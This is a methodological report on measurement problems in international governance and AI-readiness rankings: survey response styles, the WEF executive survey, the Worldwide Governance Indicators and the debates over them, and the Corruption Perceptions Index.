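A response style is a habit of using a scale in a certain way whatever the question. Harzing (2017), in *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?*, distinguishes four: acquiescence (leaning towards agreement or the positive end), disacquiescence (leaning towards disagreement), extreme responding (picking the ends of the scale) and midpoint responding (picking the middle). Acquiescence raises a country's average on every positively worded question. Extreme responding pushes an average away from the middle, so it raises the scores of countries whose executives are mostly satisfied and lowers the scores of countries whose executives are mostly dissatisfied.

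The World Bank's *Firm Surveys* (2025), a set of conference slides, includes an example from the WEF. On a 1-to-7 scale, people in country A never use 1 or 7, while people in country B use only 3 to 7. Suppose each group compresses the full scale evenly into the range it uses. Conditions that deserve a 4 then get a 4 in A and a 5 in B, and conditions that deserve a 5.5 get a 5 in A and a 6 in B. At every level, B scores one point higher than A for the same conditions.

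People may also judge their country against a local standard. In the WEF's second example, executives in one country compare it with the top economies, while those in another compare theirs with the regional average. If the average legal system in a region deserves a 3 and executives there treat it as a 4, every country in the region gains a point. Rankings within the region stay the same, but its gap with stronger regions shrinks, so the ratings can hide how far the region lags.

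The World Bank's interviews with firms, in the same slides, fit this pattern. Managers in Latin America and the Caribbean spent 14.7 percent of their time on government regulation, the most of any region, while managers in the Middle East and North Africa spent 4.3 percent, the least. But 31.2 percent of Middle Eastern and North African firms named tax administration as a major obstacle, compared with 13.9 percent in Latin America and the Caribbean. The contrast may be real, since regulation and tax administration are different subjects, but it would also appear if firms used to heavy paperwork complained less about it.

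### What the studies measured

Baumgartner and Steenkamp, in *Response styles in marketing research* (2001), studied large representative samples of consumers in 11 EU countries. Health consciousness correlated at 0.28 with ethnocentrism, although theory gives no reason to expect a link. After they controlled for response style, the correlation fell to 0.02. The more plausible correlation between health consciousness and quality consciousness fell from 0.40 to 0.20. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, who report these figures in their review *Response Styles in Survey Research*, add that adjusting for response style can also substantially change the results of invariance tests.

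Harzing's 2006 study of 26 countries found large national differences in response styles. Southern Europeans and most Latin Americans were more acquiescent than northern and western Europeans. Japan had the lowest acquiescence and the most midpoint responses of any country. Respondents in China and Hong Kong also favoured the midpoint, while those in India and Malaysia tended to avoid it. Malaysians of Chinese descent answered differently from Malays, so a national average depends partly on who is in the sample.

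*Response Styles In Rating Scales* (Van Herk, Poortinga and Verhallen, 2004) also found that acquiescent and extreme answers were more common in Greece, Italy and Spain than in France, Germany and the United Kingdom. The ratings did not match national consumer statistics or what people said they did.

Response styles also vary with language and survey method. People who answer in a second language agree with statements less often, use the ends of the scale less and choose the midpoint more. Harzing found that differences between countries were smaller in English questionnaires than in questionnaires in people's own languages. Telephone surveys produce more agreement and more extreme answers than face-to-face, paper or web surveys.

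Personal characteristics explain little of the variation in individuals' response styles. Age, education and similar traits accounted for between 1.4 and 8.3 percent of it in a Belgian sample that Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) likewise found that they explained under 6 percent of the differences in how individuals use a scale. Differences between countries are much more predictable. In one study, national characteristics explained 63 percent of these differences for acquiescence and 75 percent for extreme responding.

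Those two percentages measure how well a country's characteristics predict its response style, not how much of the gap between two countries' ratings comes from style. None of the studies above measured that share for ratings of government, so anyone adjusting an AI index for style has to assume how large it is.

The same study found that both styles are more common in corrupt societies. If that holds for executives, perception-based indicators overrate badly governed countries the most and so understate the gap between them and well-governed ones.

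### The Executive Opinion Survey

According to the World Economic Forum's *Executive Opinion Survey 2023* (2023), the survey reached over 16,000 executives, and the WEF kept 11,240 responses from 113 economies. Local partner organisations recruit the executives. The questionnaire has 69 questions in 40 languages, and its scale runs from "among the worst in the world" to "among the best in the world". Respondents therefore have to judge against a global standard, but an executive who has worked in only one region may not know what the best or worst in the world looks like. The 2025 edition has over 11,000 responses from 116 economies, according to the insurance broker Marsh's *Global Risks for Business*. The World Economic Forum's *Executive Opinion Survey* page now lists AI among the survey's themes.

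National samples are small. *The Executive Opinion Survey* (Browne, Geiger and Gutknecht, 2013) reports a median of 85.5 respondents per country, with 31 in Seychelles. The WEF averages scores over two years, giving the newer year 55 percent of the weight if the samples are equal in size. This reduces random error, but neither averaging nor a larger sample removes a response style that most of a country's executives share.

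Screening out outliers doesn't remove response-style bias. In 2013 the World Economic Forum dropped answers more than three standard deviations from the average for the respondent's country. In a country where nearly everyone rates generously, that test would be more likely to drop a harsh rater than a generous one.

Critics have also questioned who answers the surveys. *WEF Competitiveness Survey limited to big firms' sentiments*, a news report from Manila, quotes a WEF official as saying that the Philippine respondents came mostly from large corporations. The 2023 guidelines require at least a third of the companies to be small and a third to be large. According to the WEF's slides, partners must be independent of government, but 20 of the roughly 120 partners are ministries and state bodies. The WEF replies that partners cannot see executives' online answers.

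The WEF acknowledges response style and has changed its policy on it. After a review by the polling company Gallup in 2012, it decided against reweighting the data for cultural bias because it judged that anchoring mechanisms had limited effect and could add noise. By 2023 it was correcting some economies' scores. It fits one regression line for all countries, relating each country's average survey score to its average score on "hard" statistics, and moves the survey scores towards that line.

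If the line predicts a survey average of 4.0 from a country's statistics but its executives give 4.6, the correction treats some or all of the extra 0.6 as response style. That is right if the executives are generous raters. But if the country's courts and regulators are better than its statistics suggest, the correction removes information the survey is meant to collect. It also pulls the survey results towards the statistics, so an index that averages the two has less independent evidence than it appears to. The WEF's method note doesn't list the corrected economies or the size of the corrections, so users can't judge how often this happens.

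Response styles distort results less when a country is compared with itself over time. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite evidence that people's styles are stable over one to four years, and a constant bias cancels out when one year's score is subtracted from another's. The survey method also has to stay the same. In 2013 many countries collected no answers online, but by 2023 over 95 percent of all answers were digital. A country's rise between those years could partly reflect the change of method or the new correction.

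### Officials' self-assessments and surveys of trust in AI

Publishers who want data specific to AI could turn to newer surveys, such as the AI Readiness Check run by Apolitical, a learning platform for public servants. Apolitical (2026) reports that 5,000 officials from 26 countries completed the check in 2025. That is an average of 192 per country, and because they chose to take the free test, they are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. Officials may also judge readiness by different standards. Staff in a ministry that has just bought its first chatbot may feel well ahead, while staff elsewhere who run dozens of systems may be more aware of what is missing. National averages from the check are therefore weak evidence of which civil service is better prepared, though the answers could still help a government find gaps in its own training.

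The largest recent survey of trust in AI is much better designed. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, questioned 48,340 people in 47 countries, which they chose partly for their high regional ranks on the Oxford index. Professional translators translated the questionnaire, then translated it back as a check. The researchers removed people who rushed, failed attention checks or gave implausible answers. Average trust ranges from 3.2 out of 7 in Finland to 5.3 in Nigeria, according to the full report from KPMG (2025), which helped fund the research.

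The methodological appendix, however, describes no measurement of response style. It reports alphas between 0.81 and 0.96 for the multi-item scales, but response style can raise alpha by making answers to similar questions correlate. It also reports that the differences between countries remain after controlling for age and education. Such traits explain so little of how people use a scale that these controls cannot remove much of the effect of response style.

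The survey also asked about risks, so the published averages allow a rough check. People who tend to give high answers whatever the question should report both more trust and more risk, but across the 47 countries trust and perceived risk correlate at −0.29. Nigeria, Egypt and China combine some of the highest trust with some of the lowest perceived risk, so acquiescence alone cannot explain their position. People there may still want to sound positive about technology, which would raise reported trust and lower reported risk.

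Some countries' scores fit Harzing's descriptions. Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico all score 3.9 out of 5 on benefits, well above the 47-country average of 3.5, and 3.6 to 3.8 on risks, also above average. Japan scores 3.1 on both, below average. Differences in acquiescence could produce both patterns, though people in Latin America may instead expect both more benefits and more risks from AI. Trust scores in 23 of the 47 countries lie between 3.7 and 4.1, so a difference of 0.4 due to response style could reorder about half the table, but it could not close the 2.1-point gap between Finland and Nigeria.

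A question with only two answers avoids extreme and midpoint responding but has other problems. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analyses a World Values Survey question on whether AI is good or bad for humanity, which was put to 40,960 people in 24 countries. In seven countries, at least 10 percent of people didn't know, didn't answer or had no usable record. The estimated share of people with a view on AI changed by up to 32.4 percentage points in a country, depending on how the researchers treated "don't know". Nobody in Morocco or Singapore is recorded as never having heard of AI, which may be because of the questionnaire. Flanders and Nungsari also say that the shared codebook cannot establish that the national translations are equivalent.

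### How a style shift passes into a total

Let d be the difference that style makes to a country's average on one question, and w the weight of that question in the index. With min-max rescaling to a range from 0 to 100, the total moves by

shift = 100 × w × d / (x_max − x_min)

Acquiescence could plausibly raise a country's average rating by 0.4 points. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate by the survey methodologist Jon Krosnick that acquiescence has an effect of around 10 percent. If an extra tenth of a country's executives answered 6 when their considered rating was 2, the national average would rise by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 points.

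If the publisher rescales an item using the full 1-to-7 scale, a shift of 0.4 changes the item's score by 6.7 points out of 100. That changes the total by 0.17 points if the item has a weight of 1/40, and by 0.83 points if it has a weight of 1/8. The IMF's item on how well the law adapts to digital business has a weight of 1/8 if items count equally within each part.

But a national response style affects every question in the survey. The six WEF items make up about 24 percent of the IMF total, so the same shift on all six moves the total by 1.6 points.

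The IMF rescales scores using the lowest and highest national averages, which never span the whole scale. A given shift changes the rescaled score more when the range between those averages is narrower. The table uses a hypothetical range of 3 points, then the 2.1-point range found in the trust survey.

| Where style adds 0.4 | Weight in total | Rescaled over 6 points | Over 3 points | Over 2.1 points |
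|---|---|---|---|---|
| One item among ten in its part | 1/40 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| One item among two in its part | 1/8 | 0.83 | 1.67 | 2.38 |
| All six WEF items | 0.24 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.5 |

The IMF scores 174 countries on a 100-point scale, so the average gap between countries adjacent in the ranking is at most 0.58 points (100/173). If their scores span 60 points, the average gap is 0.35. A shift of 0.17 points then equals about half a place, 0.83 more than two places, and 3.2 about nine. Gaps are smaller where countries cluster. On the Oxford pillars other than Policy Capacity, for instance, Switzerland and the four countries behind it are within 0.15 points of one another, so even the smallest shift in the table could change their order.

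Response style in one country can also change another country's score. Suppose national averages on an item run from 2.5 to 5.5 and are rescaled to run from 0 to 100, and 0.4 of the top country's 5.5 comes from response style. A country averaging 4.0 gets 50 points. Without that 0.4, the top average would be 5.1 and the same country would get 58.

These shifts are too small to undermine a comparison between countries 20 points apart, but they matter for claims about differences of a few places in the ranking, which press releases tend to make. They also matter more for the regulation and ethics part on its own, where the single WEF item counts for half. There, a shift of 0.4 in the item moves the score by 3.3 points if the item is rescaled over its full range, and by 6.7 points if it is rescaled over a range of 3.

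### Remedies and their costs

**Balanced wording.** A questionnaire can word half of its items positively and half negatively. Suppose a respondent's considered view is 4 on a 1-to-7 scale, but they add 0.4 to every answer. They give 4.4 to "The rules are clear" and 4.4 to "The rules are confusing". The researcher reverses the second answer to 8 − 4.4 = 3.6, so the errors cancel and the average is 4.0. Balanced wording doesn't correct for extreme responding or local standards, and good reversed items are hard to write. Respondents may also understand a reversed item differently, so the answers can diverge for reasons other than acquiescence.

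**Other answer formats.** Harzing found that moving from five answer options to seven reduced extreme and midpoint responding but did very little to reduce acquiescence. Asking people to rank options removed all four styles, but rankings give only relative information. If executives in Kenya and Norway ranked their governments' weaknesses and both groups put courts ahead of broadband, researchers still wouldn't know which country has the better courts.

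Researchers can standardise within each person by subtracting the person's average answer from each of their answers and dividing by that person's standard deviation. *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) did this with 36 ratings per participant. The method completely removes the effects of generous and extreme rating, but it also removes any real difference in overall level, because every person's average, and so every country's average across the whole questionnaire, becomes zero. That was acceptable in the music study, which looked at which sounds people matched with which tastes, but it makes the method unsuitable for ranking countries by overall level.

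**Modelling style as a factor.** The factor model gets one more term:

x = ν + λη + κs + ε

Here s is the respondent's style and κ (kappa) is how strongly that style affects answers to the question. To estimate s separately from the construct, researchers add unrelated questions, since someone who agrees with all of them is probably agreeing out of habit. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas recommend this approach and suggest five extra questions for each style, or 10 to 14 in a study devoted to style. The added questions make the survey longer, and the estimate depends on the method. In one comparison, acquiescence measured from added questions and from the survey's existing questions had the same average, but the two measures were at best weakly correlated across people.

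A correction estimated in one survey may not transfer to another either. *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons* (Reynolds, Diamantopoulos and Simintiras, 2006) found that national differences in response style change with the question format. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026), a study of political attitudes in 155 countries, found that different survey programmes placed the same national population up to 1.04 standard deviations apart. Consecutive waves of a programme that repeated its questions differed by only 0.02 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. Response style is one of several possible reasons why programmes disagree, and an index that mixes surveys is exposed to all of them.

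Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of invented cases, which respondents rate on the same scale they use for their own case. They address differences in local standards as well as response habits. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), for example, had people rate five fictional lives from 0 to 10 to learn how each person used the scale. For AI governance, executives could rate one invented country with a weak regulator and another with a strong one.

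Suppose executives in country A rate the two invented countries 2 and 5 and their own country 4. Executives in B rate them 5 and 7 and their own country 5. On raw ratings, B is ahead, 5 to 4. Relative to the vignettes, A is ahead, because its rating falls between those of the weak and strong cases, while B's only equals that of the weak one. Gary King and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2004, reported a similar reversal, in which Chinese respondents claimed more say in their government than Mexican respondents did, but Mexico ranked higher after adjustment with the vignettes.

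King and colleagues rely on two assumptions. Response consistency means that people rate their own case by the same standard as the fictional ones. It would fail if executives judged a fictional regulator frankly but their own cautiously. Vignette equivalence means that people everywhere understand the fictional case in the same way. It would fail if people in one country took "an independent regulator" to mean a powerful agency and people in another took it to mean a small office without a budget.

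Tests of these assumptions have had mixed results. In 2011 Arthur van Soest and colleagues found that vignettes brought Irish students' ratings of their own drinking closer to a more objective measure. That year Teresa Bago d'Uva and colleagues rejected both assumptions for older English people's reports of their physical functioning. Rating a government is not much like either task, and respondents also have a political reason to answer differently about their own country.

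Vignettes also take up respondents' time. Two for each of the WEF's 69 questions would add 138 ratings to a survey that executives already complete as a favour. Using them for only a handful of questions would take less time, but the WEF would then have to assume that executives use the scale in the same way on all the others.

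## What critics of the Worldwide Governance Indicators found

Economists and political scientists have argued for twenty years over whether the Worldwide Governance Indicators can be used to compare countries. The dispute matters for AI rankings because earlier editions of the Oxford index included WGI scores, and the IMF's index still contains an item built partly from the same data. It is also unusually well documented, because Daniel Kaufmann and Aart Kraay, who created the indicators at the World Bank, answered their critics in print, and the Bank publishes most of the source data and the code.

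*The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Kaufmann and Kraay, 2024) describes how the WGI team combines 35 existing sources of opinion, including the WEF's survey of executives, household surveys such as Afrobarometer, and the ratings that commercial risk agencies sell to investors. The team collects no data of its own. It produces six scores for each of more than 200 economies. Two cover politics (voice and accountability, and political stability), two cover the capacity of the state (government effectiveness and regulatory quality), and two cover respect for institutions (rule of law, and control of corruption).

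### How the sources become one score

Kaufmann and Kraay treat each source as an imperfect signal of something nobody can observe directly. For each of the six dimensions they write

y = α + β(g + ε)

Here y is the source's score for a country, g is the country's governance and ε is the source's error. The intercept α and the slope β convert governance into the source's units, since one organisation may score countries from 1 to 6 and another may use a scale from 0 to 10 but rarely give a score below 6. Across countries, g has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

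The statistical model behind the Worldwide Governance Indicators is nearly the factor model from survey research, with sources in place of questions and countries in place of respondents. Each source has one intercept (α) and one loading (β) for all countries, so the model assumes the equality across groups that survey researchers test for. If a source rates one region more harshly than others, the difference ends up in the error term (ε), or in the governance estimate (g) if the other sources share the bias.

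The estimate of governance is a weighted sum of the rescaled scores:

estimate = Σ w × (y − α) / β, with w = p / (1 + Σp)

The precision p is 1/σ², where σ² is the variance of the source's error, so a more precise source gets more weight. The estimate has a standard deviation of 1/√(1 + Σp), and the published margin of error, for 90 percent confidence, is 1.64 times that. According to the World Bank's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a score based on one source has a margin about twice as large as a score based on five, and the typical country has about nine sources. The first comparison implies a precision of about 3 for an average source, so nine such sources give a margin of about ±0.31 on a scale from roughly −2.5 to 2.5.

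The formula does not account for how much raters disagree about a particular country, so two countries with the same nine sources have the same margin even if the raters are unanimous about one and far apart on the other. For the Corruption Perceptions Index, by contrast, Transparency International's *Short Methodology Note* bases the standard error on how much each country's source scores vary.

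### Why an echo gains weight

Since g is unobservable, the only way to estimate a source's error is from its correlations with other sources. With three sources A, B and C, the share of A's variation that the model attributes to governance is

share for A = r(AB) × r(AC) / r(BC)

and p is that share divided by one minus the share.

Suppose three agencies, A, B and C, are equally accurate, with governance accounting for 60 percent of the variation in each one's scores. If their errors are independent, the scores of every pair correlate at 0.60. Then suppose B's analysts start reading A's report before scoring. B becomes no more accurate, but its errors come to resemble A's, and the correlation between their scores rises to 0.90.

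| | Independent errors | B echoes A |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of A with B | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Correlation of C with A and with B | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Share attributed to governance in A, B, C | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.40 |
| Weights of A, B, C | 0.27, 0.27, 0.27 | 0.46, 0.46, 0.03 |
| Margin the model reports | ±0.70 | ±0.37 |
| Actual margin | ±0.70 | ±1.00 |

C has lost almost all its weight, although it is now the only source with independent information. If A and B place a country one standard deviation above average and C places it one below, the country's estimate rises from 0.35 to 0.91 after the echo begins. The reported margin of error shrinks even though the real margin grows. A simple average would correlate with true governance at 0.87 here, compared with 0.81 for the weighted score.

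With nine sources, one source echoing another does less damage, because the other seven show how closely A and B really follow the rest. But sources that correlate more strongly with each other still receive more weight, as the World Bank openly states.

### What the scores are supposed to measure

Most of the early criticism came from four 2006 papers, by Arndt and Oman, Knack, Kurtz and Schrank, and Thomas. In *The worldwide governance indicators project*, Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2007) grouped the critics' objections into eleven and rejected them. Some of their replies are much more convincing than others.

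Thomas objected that the indicators lack construct validity, meaning that nobody has shown that they measure the concepts they are named after. Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2009), in *Response to “What Do the Worldwide Governance Indicators Measure?”*, summarise the objection in two parts. First, the definitions of terms such as "rule of law" have too little basis in theory. Second, a valid measure should correlate with variables it is related to in theory, and not with unrelated ones.

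They reply to the first part that scholars have never agreed on a definition of governance, and that Thomas did not show that other definitions would change the scores. They answer the second with a joke theory that countries early in the alphabet are less corrupt. The WGI corruption score has a correlation of only −0.06 with alphabetical order, while the World Bank's three-letter country codes have a correlation of 0.85, so choosing the measure that best fits the theory would favour the codes as a measure of corruption. They use this example to argue that someone who picks the corruption measure that correlates best with income can no longer use it to test whether corruption affects income.

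The warning is sound, but it doesn't invalidate the test. The alphabet theory fails because nobody has any reason to believe it. If a corruption score were no worse in countries where auditors found more missing money, there would be reason to doubt the score, and that check assumes nothing about economic growth.

In *Conceptualizing and Measuring Institutions*, Kurtz and Schrank ask whether Italy's rule of law changed as much as its score suggests, or whether the measure changed. In 1999 Kaufmann and colleagues defined the rule of law as respect for the rules that govern dealings between citizens and the state, but later versions stressed contracts, police, courts and crime. Italy's score fell from 0.97 in 1996 to 0.37 in 2006, below Tunisia's 0.38 and Botswana's 0.63. Kurtz and Schrank do not claim to know why, and the list of sources also grew over those years. Italy's standard error in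 2006 was 0.14, which gives a range of 0.14 to 0.60, so Tunisia was not reliably ahead, but measurement error is less likely to explain the fall in Italy's score.

More important for AI, they found that the rule of law score omitted or played down tax, labour, food, drug and safety inspectorates, financial supervisors and environmental monitors. An AI regulator would resemble those bodies more than it would resemble the police. Regulatory quality, which the Oxford index used until recently, is no better suited, because the World Bank defines it by how well rules promote private sector development. A government that imposed an effective but costly safety rule on AI firms could lose points. Kaufmann and colleagues can define the score this way, but an index publisher that uses it to represent capacity to govern AI changes its meaning.

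Langbein and Knack (2010) tested whether the six scores measure one thing. They fitted two models, one in which the other five dimensions cause corruption and one in which a single hidden factor, good government, drives all six. Both fitted well, and they concluded that the indicators amount to a tautology. Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2010), in *Response to: "The Worldwide Governance Indicators: Six, One, or None"*, point out that both models reflect the same fact, that the six scores correlate strongly. Education and earnings also correlate, and nobody takes that as evidence that either is mismeasured.

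They are right about the logic. Langbein and Knack's evidence cannot show that the scores are invalid. It leaves a practical difficulty, though, for anyone who reads the six as a profile of strengths and weaknesses. When two scores are equally reliable, the reliability of the gap between them is

(ρ − r) / (1 − r)

where ρ is the reliability of each score and r is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0.95 and r is 0.90, only half of the variation in the gap is real. Kaufmann and Kraay decline to average the six into one score because many sources feed several dimensions, which makes the errors hard to track. The IMF's index averages two of them into one item anyway.

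### Recent growth and the views of business

Raters may score a government higher simply because its economy is booming, which critics call a halo effect. Kurtz and Schrank tested this by regressing the government effectiveness score on growth over the previous two years, controlling for income, schooling and population, and found that faster growth was associated with higher scores. Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2006), in *Growth and Governance*, repeated the test for all six dimensions in each of seven years, and growth had a significant positive effect in 32 of the 42 regressions.

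They then took the logarithm of income and replaced the schooling measure with secondary enrolment, which raised the sample from about 100 countries to about 150. Only six of the 42 effects were still positive and significant, and seven were significantly negative. Because they changed the income measure, the schooling measure and the sample together, the result doesn't show which change removed the effect. In another test, on the original sample, they added growth over the previous twenty years. Short-term growth then mattered in only one of five years, which fits their explanation that good government produces lasting growth.

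Even in Kurtz and Schrank's own specification, the halo effect of economic growth accounted for between 1.6 and 5.6 percent of the variation in government effectiveness, which is good evidence against the claim that the indicators mostly record economic performance. But the same coefficients imply that growing five percentage points a year faster than another country adds between 0.13 and 0.29 to a country's score, up to about the size of a typical margin of error. Part of that may reflect better government, but users should be careful with a narrow lead when comparing a booming economy with a stagnant neighbour.

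Kurtz and Schrank also argue that the sources overrepresent business, which may prefer light taxes and few rules. Kaufmann and colleagues reply that executives rank countries much as everyone else does. In 2005 the WEF survey's rating of government effectiveness correlated at 0.74 with the World Bank's own staff assessments and at 0.70 with Afrobarometer's household survey across 23 African countries. Another survey of firms in eastern Europe and central Asia correlated with the WEF rating at only 0.43.

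Their table can also be read the other way. The WEF survey's average correlation is 0.81 with the six commercial risk agencies and 0.64 with the nine public, non-profit and household sources. A shared business outlook would produce such a gap, but several of the nine sources cover a single region, and a narrow range of countries also lowers correlations. The table is therefore weak evidence either way. Kurtz and Schrank also found that Afrobarometer respondents who call themselves businesspeople rate government services more favourably than other respondents do. If this difference is the same in every country, the intercept α absorbs it and the scores are unaffected. It would affect the scores if it were larger in some countries than in others, but neither side tested that.

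### Shared errors and different raters

Averaging many sources reduces error only if the errors are at least partly independent. Critics pointed out that analysts at different agencies may read each other's ratings or the same newspapers. Kaufmann and colleagues replied in 2007 that sources are unlikely to make exactly the same errors, and that agreement may mean they are right. Kaufmann and Kraay exclude assessments that draw explicitly on other sources, and in 2024 they found no clear evidence of correlated errors.

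Sources may agree because they are accurate or because they copy one another, and the data look the same in both cases. If a country has nine sources that correlate with one another at 0.75, the model's margin of error is the same either way, but the true margin is wider if the sources copied one another.

| Correlation between the sources' errors | Reported margin | Actual margin |
|---|---|---|
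| 0 | ±0.31 | ±0.31 |
| 0.1 | ±0.31 | ±0.44 |
| 0.3 | ±0.31 | ±0.69 |

Kaufmann and Kraay also show that weighting every source equally gives very similar scores. This answers the concern about weights, but when one source repeats another's judgment, equal weighting still counts that judgment twice and leaves the margin of error too narrow. The criticism about repeated judgments has held up better than the others, so it is safer to read the published margins as minimums.

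Arndt and Oman, and Knack, also objected that different raters score different countries. The African Development Bank rates only African countries and the Latinobarómetro survey covers 18 in Latin America, so Kenya and Chile have only the global sources in common. Kaufmann and colleagues answer that the model converts all sources into common units. It does, but a country's estimate also depends on how many sources it has. Suppose every available source places a country at −2. Its estimate is −1.93 with nine sources of average precision and −1.50 with one, because the model pulls countries with few sources towards the world average. This can make a badly governed country look better and a well-governed one look worse.

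Regional sources cannot correct a bias that the global sources have against a whole region. The World Bank estimates the regional sources' intercepts and slopes by regression on the scores from globally representative sources, so the rescaled ratings from African sources match, on average, what the global sources already imply for the same countries. The African sources can reorder African countries among themselves, but they cannot raise the continent's average if global raters mark it too low. Anyone who uses the WGI to say that a region lags is relying almost entirely on the global sources.

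### The December 2025 revision

New managers at the World Bank took over the indicators in 2025 and revised the method. A committee of sixteen experts advised them, five of whom, including Kraay, work for the World Bank Group. Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025) describe the changes in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* and recalculate every score back to 1996.

Kaufmann and Kraay now screen sources against six written criteria, including documented methods and independence from national governments. They removed three sources that failed: a French agency's database, the US State Department's report on human trafficking and a consultancy's survey of corruption in Asia. They added the Arab Barometer, the Asian Barometer and the Eurobarometer, so the total is still 35. They don't apply the independence rule strictly, because they kept the Political Terror Scale, which they describe as academics'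 coding of State Department data. The three new household surveys add the views of more ordinary citizens, but as regional sources they have the limit described above.

Jiang and colleagues also reassigned individual indicators, of which there are more than 400. An indicator can now count towards two dimensions. For example, the World Bank's rating of transparency, accountability and corruption counts towards both Voice and Accountability and Control of Corruption. They acknowledge that this mechanically raises the correlation between dimensions, which makes Langbein and Knack's question harder to answer.

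The World Bank dropped 27 political indicators, including measures of freedom of association, because research had not linked them firmly enough to economic outcomes, they were too vague, or they described events outside a government's control. Scores with and without these indicators correlate at 0.99. The first reason is hard to reconcile with the 2009 reply to Thomas. A researcher who now finds that voice and accountability is correlated with growth is using a measure whose components the World Bank kept partly because earlier studies had linked them to growth.

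Kaufmann and Kraay also changed the model. Until 2024 they fixed the world average at zero every year, so a country could move only relative to others. In the revised model, the average can rise or fall, while each source's intercept, slope and precision stay constant over time. In the new estimates, regulatory quality has improved worldwide since 1996, and government effectiveness rose until about 2016. Rule of law and control of corruption have no clear global trend.

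The new scores run from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (g − g_worst) / (g_best − g_worst)

Two hypothetical countries set the ends of the scale, one with the highest possible rating on every globally representative source and one with the lowest. Changes in real countries' ratings can't move these ends, whereas min-max scores depend on which countries come first and last. The World Bank's term for these scores, "absolute", is slightly overstated. The WEF's scale is relative to the rest of the world, so if every country improved equally and executives answered as asked, their ratings would not change.

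In an annex, Jiang and colleagues compare the 2023 scores under the old and new methods. Changes in sources and indicators explain most of the difference in five dimensions, but the new model explains more of it than they do in regulatory quality. The annex charts the shift for each country but does not give an average.

### What the margins allow

Kaufmann, Kraay and Zoido-Lobatón warned in 1999 that precise rankings of countries by governance are misleading, because small differences in rank are unlikely to be significant. The revised data support this. In 2024, the 90 percent intervals did not overlap for about 60 percent of country pairs. That share ranged from 55 percent for political stability to 69 percent for voice and accountability and for rule of law. In a table of 200 economies, the average country is therefore indistinguishable from about 80 others.

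The World Bank's rule of thumb is that two countries' scores do not differ significantly if their intervals overlap. This is stricter than an ordinary test at the 90 percent level. With margins of 0.31, the intervals separate only when the scores are 0.62 apart, but a gap of 0.44 would be significant in the ordinary test. Some countries with overlapping intervals do differ, so overlap is a reason not to claim a difference, but it does not prove that the countries are equal. If the sources share errors, the margins are too narrow and the stricter rule is better.

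Change over time is harder to establish. Between 2004 and 2024, raw scores rose for 54 percent of economies and fell for 46 percent, but only about 7 percent improved significantly and about 6 percent declined significantly. The World Bank adds that most year-to-year changes are too small to be meaningful.

Jiang and colleagues tested how much their choices affect the scores. Dropping each of the 35 sources in turn gave scores that correlated with the original ones at between 0.96 and 1.00. Weighting the sources equally gave correlations of at least 0.97. When they stopped carrying old survey results forward into years without a survey, the correlations stayed above 0.99 and standard errors rose by 3 to 8 percent on average.

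Those correlations are much more reassuring about broad patterns than about ranks. If two versions of a score correlate at 0.97, a country's score typically differs between them by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is nearly 20 places near the middle of a 200-country table. All the tests also reuse the same raters, so they cannot detect errors that most of the raters share.

Jiang and colleagues describe the indicators as an "entry point" for finding where a closer look is needed, "rather than a tool for detailed, problem-specific diagnostics". An analyst might examine a country's regulators because of a low regulatory quality score, but could not learn from the score which regulator is failing or whether last year's reform worked.

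### What an AI index can borrow

According to the World Bank, most other indicators of governance and the investment climate do not state how imprecise they are. Readers of an AI ranking can check whether it prints an interval beside each score, and should assume wide intervals if it doesn't. Reporting scores to two decimal places, as the corrected Oxford table does, is not evidence of accuracy.

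The borrowed WGI items have their own margins of error. An error of 0.31 on a five-point range is about 6 points out of 100. If the IMF's item on government effectiveness and accountability has that error and counts for an eighth of the total, it alone can move the total by 0.8 points, or one to two places at the index's average spacing between countries. The WEF survey was a source for the government effectiveness score in 2005 and is still a WGI source. The IMF also uses six of the survey's items directly, so the same executives' answering habits may affect the IMF total twice.

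The World Bank's model would not produce reliable margins of error for readiness indices, because it treats every source as a signal of the same thing. Most readiness indicators are formative, meaning that they are components that together define readiness. The model would also give the most weight to indicators that move together, which in these indices are mostly the ones that follow national income. An indicator specific to AI, such as whether a government assesses the risk of its own systems, might correlate weakly with the rest and have almost no influence on the score. For document-based items, having a second team rescore a sample would give a more realistic estimate of error.

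Recalculating past scores is easier to copy. When the World Bank changed its method, it rebuilt 28 years of scores, so a government can still compare its 2015 and 2024 results. Egypt's two Oxford scores won't be comparable until someone recalculates them with a single method, however carefully the margins of error are estimated.

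## Who rates the countries, and what the Corruption Perceptions Index shows

Recalculating old scores with a new formula makes two years comparable only if similar raters judged the country in both. The Corruption Perceptions Index (CPI) is a useful example of what happens when the raters change, because its formula is simple and researchers have argued for years over who does the rating. Transparency International, a campaigning organisation, has published it since 1995.

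### How the index is made

Transparency International's *Corruption Perceptions Index 2025* (2026), published on 10 February 2026, scores 182 countries and territories from 0 (highly corrupt) to 100 (very clean). It combines 13 sources from 12 institutions, and two of the sources come from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung. Each source records how country experts or business people judge public-sector corruption. According to Transparency International's *The ABCs of the CPI*, the index leaves out tax fraud, money laundering, corruption in private companies and citizens' own experience of corruption.

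Transparency International puts each source on a common scale:

rescaled score = 45 + 20 × (x − m) / s

Here x is the source's rating of the country, and m and s are the source's mean and standard deviation in its baseline year. A country needs at least three sources, and its score is their simple average, rounded to a whole number. Because m and s stay fixed from year to year, a country's score doesn't change when another country's ratings change.

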